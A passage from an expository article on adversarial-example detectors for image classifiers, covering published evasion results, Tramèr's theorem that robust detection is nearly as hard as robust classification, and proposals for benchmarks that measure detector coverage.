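The first two rows suggest that evading one detector makes the others much easier to evade, at least among noise detectors. If the detectors failed independently, an attacker would have to work out how to evade each of the three separately.

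He and colleagues also attacked a version of feature squeezing that combines colour-depth reduction with median smoothing. Every attack succeeded, and the adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, below the 0.225 for the clean originals. A stricter threshold would have flagged many clean images before it caught the attacks. The MNIST result is less damaging to the defence because the average perturbation was 4.76, which He and colleagues call very small but which is well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice.

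Four years later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, evaluated four newer detectors that nobody had broken. They tested three on CIFAR-10 and the fourth, the SPAM detector of Liu and colleagues, on ImageNet. The attacker had full knowledge and had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector at a 5% false-positive rate.

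| Detector | Success in the original paper | L∞ bound of 2.6 grey levels | L∞ bound of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that attract attacks) | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (two related classifiers) | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM features | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With a bound of 8 grey levels, none of the four detectors caught anything. Even at a false-positive rate of 50%, which would make any of them unusable, attacks succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time.

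The SPAM result is limited because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of the original ensemble and left out the Spatial Rich Model, which they expected to add little. In tests by Liu and colleagues, that model substantially improved detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Including it might have forced Bryniarski and colleagues to use a larger perturbation, but nobody has shown that it would have stopped their attack.

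### Two different ways to fail

In all these studies, the attacker used a class of perturbations that the detector was supposed to cover. The pixel changes were still small under a norm, but the attacker had re-optimised them until the detector's score was normal. A detector that had caught 98% of such images could then catch none.

ColorFool passes most image filters without having been designed to, because recolouring barely affects what the filters measure. The attacker doesn't even have to know that the detector exists.

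The two failures need different remedies. A defender may be able to cover recolouring by adding features that record it and training on recoloured examples, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who also optimises against the new detector. Conversely, making a noise detector very hard to optimise against wouldn't help it detect recolouring. If a test contains only noise from an oblivious attacker, its detection rate can't show either weakness.

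### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust to all perturbations up to a size ε could use it to build a classifier robust to all perturbations up to ε/2. Researchers have tried to build such classifiers for years with limited success. This is a more general reason to doubt that such a detector can be built than the failures so far, which might only mean that researchers haven't found the right one.

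A detector here means a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The new classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

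Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must have something to find, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x. The detector accepts x′, and it labels every accepted image in that range correctly. The classifier therefore returns the correct label in every case.

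For example, with an L∞ bound of 8 grey levels, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 and the search may change it by up to another 4, so the result is never more than 8 from the original. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

There are too many candidate images to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can take up to nine whole-number levels within 4 of its current one, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. An algorithm that follows gradients may find an accepted image quickly, but it can also get stuck, and no known method is both fast and certain to succeed.

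Tramèr argues that a detector that implies a robust classifier should raise suspicion even if that classifier is too slow to run, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a shortage of data instead. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and still do much worse on new ones. Building the classifier takes no data beyond what the detector needed, so a detector that is robust at 8 grey levels should be about as surprising as a classifier that is robust at 4.

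Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He estimated each one's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%, then compared the result with the best classifier's robust accuracy at half the perturbation size.

| Detector | Dataset and perturbation size | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the size |
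|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, 4 grey levels | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20 grey levels | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10 grey levels | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The comparison assumes, as the papers claim, that a detector that catches a few fixed attacks withstands all attacks.

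The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier was correct on 39% of images for perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, and a certified detector achieved 37% for up to 8. Being able to reject images seems to about double the perturbation size a defence can handle at similar accuracy.

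### What the theorem says about colour

Robustness under one distance measure does not guarantee robustness under another. A recoloured image may differ from the original by 50 grey levels, far outside an L∞ bound of 8, so a detector that is perfect within that bound could still miss it.

The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it can cover recolouring if we choose a suitable distance. One such distance is the angle by which all the hues in a picture are rotated. The inequality holds because rotations of 20° and 15°, for example, can't add up to more than 35°. A detector robust to rotations of up to 60° would then give a classifier robust to rotations of up to 30°.

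The search is easy in this case because, apart from rounding, the classifier has to try only the 61 whole-degree rotations from −30° to 30°. By the theorem, a detector that withstood every hue rotation up to 60° would therefore provide a usable robust classifier with little extra computation. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector or such a classifier.

Richer colour attacks are harder to describe with a distance. The requirement that an image still look natural doesn't define one. A colour map may merge two colours into one, which no map can reverse, but a distance must be the same in both directions. Using the largest colour change to any pixel avoids this problem, but it also allows pixel noise, so it covers a much larger class of changes than recolouring.

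Tramèr points out a similar problem with patches. If the size of a change is the area of the smallest single patch that covers it, two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but a patch covering both has to cover the whole picture. This measure breaks the triangle inequality because the combined change is larger than the sum of the two separate ones.

### What a breakable detector is still good for

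Defenders can reply that a detector doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. Lorch and colleagues concede that combining classifiers can't fully prevent evasion, but aim to make attackers use larger changes, which a defender is more likely to spot. Granese and colleagues suggest that evading several detectors that cover the same attack may become impractical, but leave this to future work.

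Evading the detectors mostly took little extra perturbation or computing time. Combining three detectors raised the perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, and the attacks by He and colleagues took up to three minutes per image. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. Dropout did best among these studies, with a fivefold increase in the perturbation needed. A larger perturbation helps the defender only if someone looks at the image.

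There is a stronger case for using detectors against oblivious attackers, who run a published attack and never check for a detector. Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors that withstand every perturbation within a given distance, so it places no limit on how well a detector can catch these attackers' images. How useful such a detector is depends on how many attackers are oblivious and whether it covers the attacks they use.

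### Tests that would measure coverage

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors with strong attacks and on more datasets than MNIST, and showing that an attacker who knows the detector also fails to evade it. They ask researchers to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, since a detector with 60% accuracy can be useful or worthless. They also ask researchers to publish their code, which had not been done for seven of the ten detectors.

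These rules improve the individual cells of a coverage table but don't determine which rows it should have. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) attacks each image in several ways and counts a detection only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier. If a detector catches 90% of each of three attacks, its score under this rule can be as low as 70%, because the misses may fall on different images.

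The table gives their averages for five detectors on CIFAR-10. The last column is the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of attacks.

| Detector | Area under the curve | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MagNet | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| LID | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| Kernel density with dropout | 53.0% | 95.2% |

Against perturbations limited by the sum of absolute changes, feature squeezing had an area of 92.8% with the usual attack objective. Changing only the objective lowered this to 75.4% when the detector had to catch versions made with four objectives.

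This scoring rule also requires changes to existing tools. AutoAttack needs only one success per image to show that a classifier is weak, but a detector may catch that adversarial version and miss another. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) therefore modified AutoAttack before using it on detectors.

MEAD still covers a narrow range. Its attackers are oblivious, and it groups attacks by norm and size, so a detector never has to catch noise and a rotation of the same picture to score a success. It includes no recolouring. A benchmark of unforeseen attacks would instead hold back whole classes of perturbation, so that a detector's designers couldn't train or tune on them. ImageNet-UA does this for classifiers, with attacks such as simulated snow. A version for detectors could work like this:

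1. Include every class: noise under several norms, sparse changes, patches, smooth perturbations, recolouring, warps and generated images.
2. Fix one threshold for all of them, and report false positives on edited photographs separately.
3. Train the detector once with each class included and once with that class held back.
4. Record the size of each perturbation and how often it fools the classifier.
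5. Report the lowest rate as well as the average, with separate columns for oblivious and detector-aware attackers.

The number of clean images matters too. If a detector raises no false alarms on n images, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The service in the first section needed a rate of about one in ten thousand for half its alarms to be real. To show that a detector meets that standard, a test would need about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.
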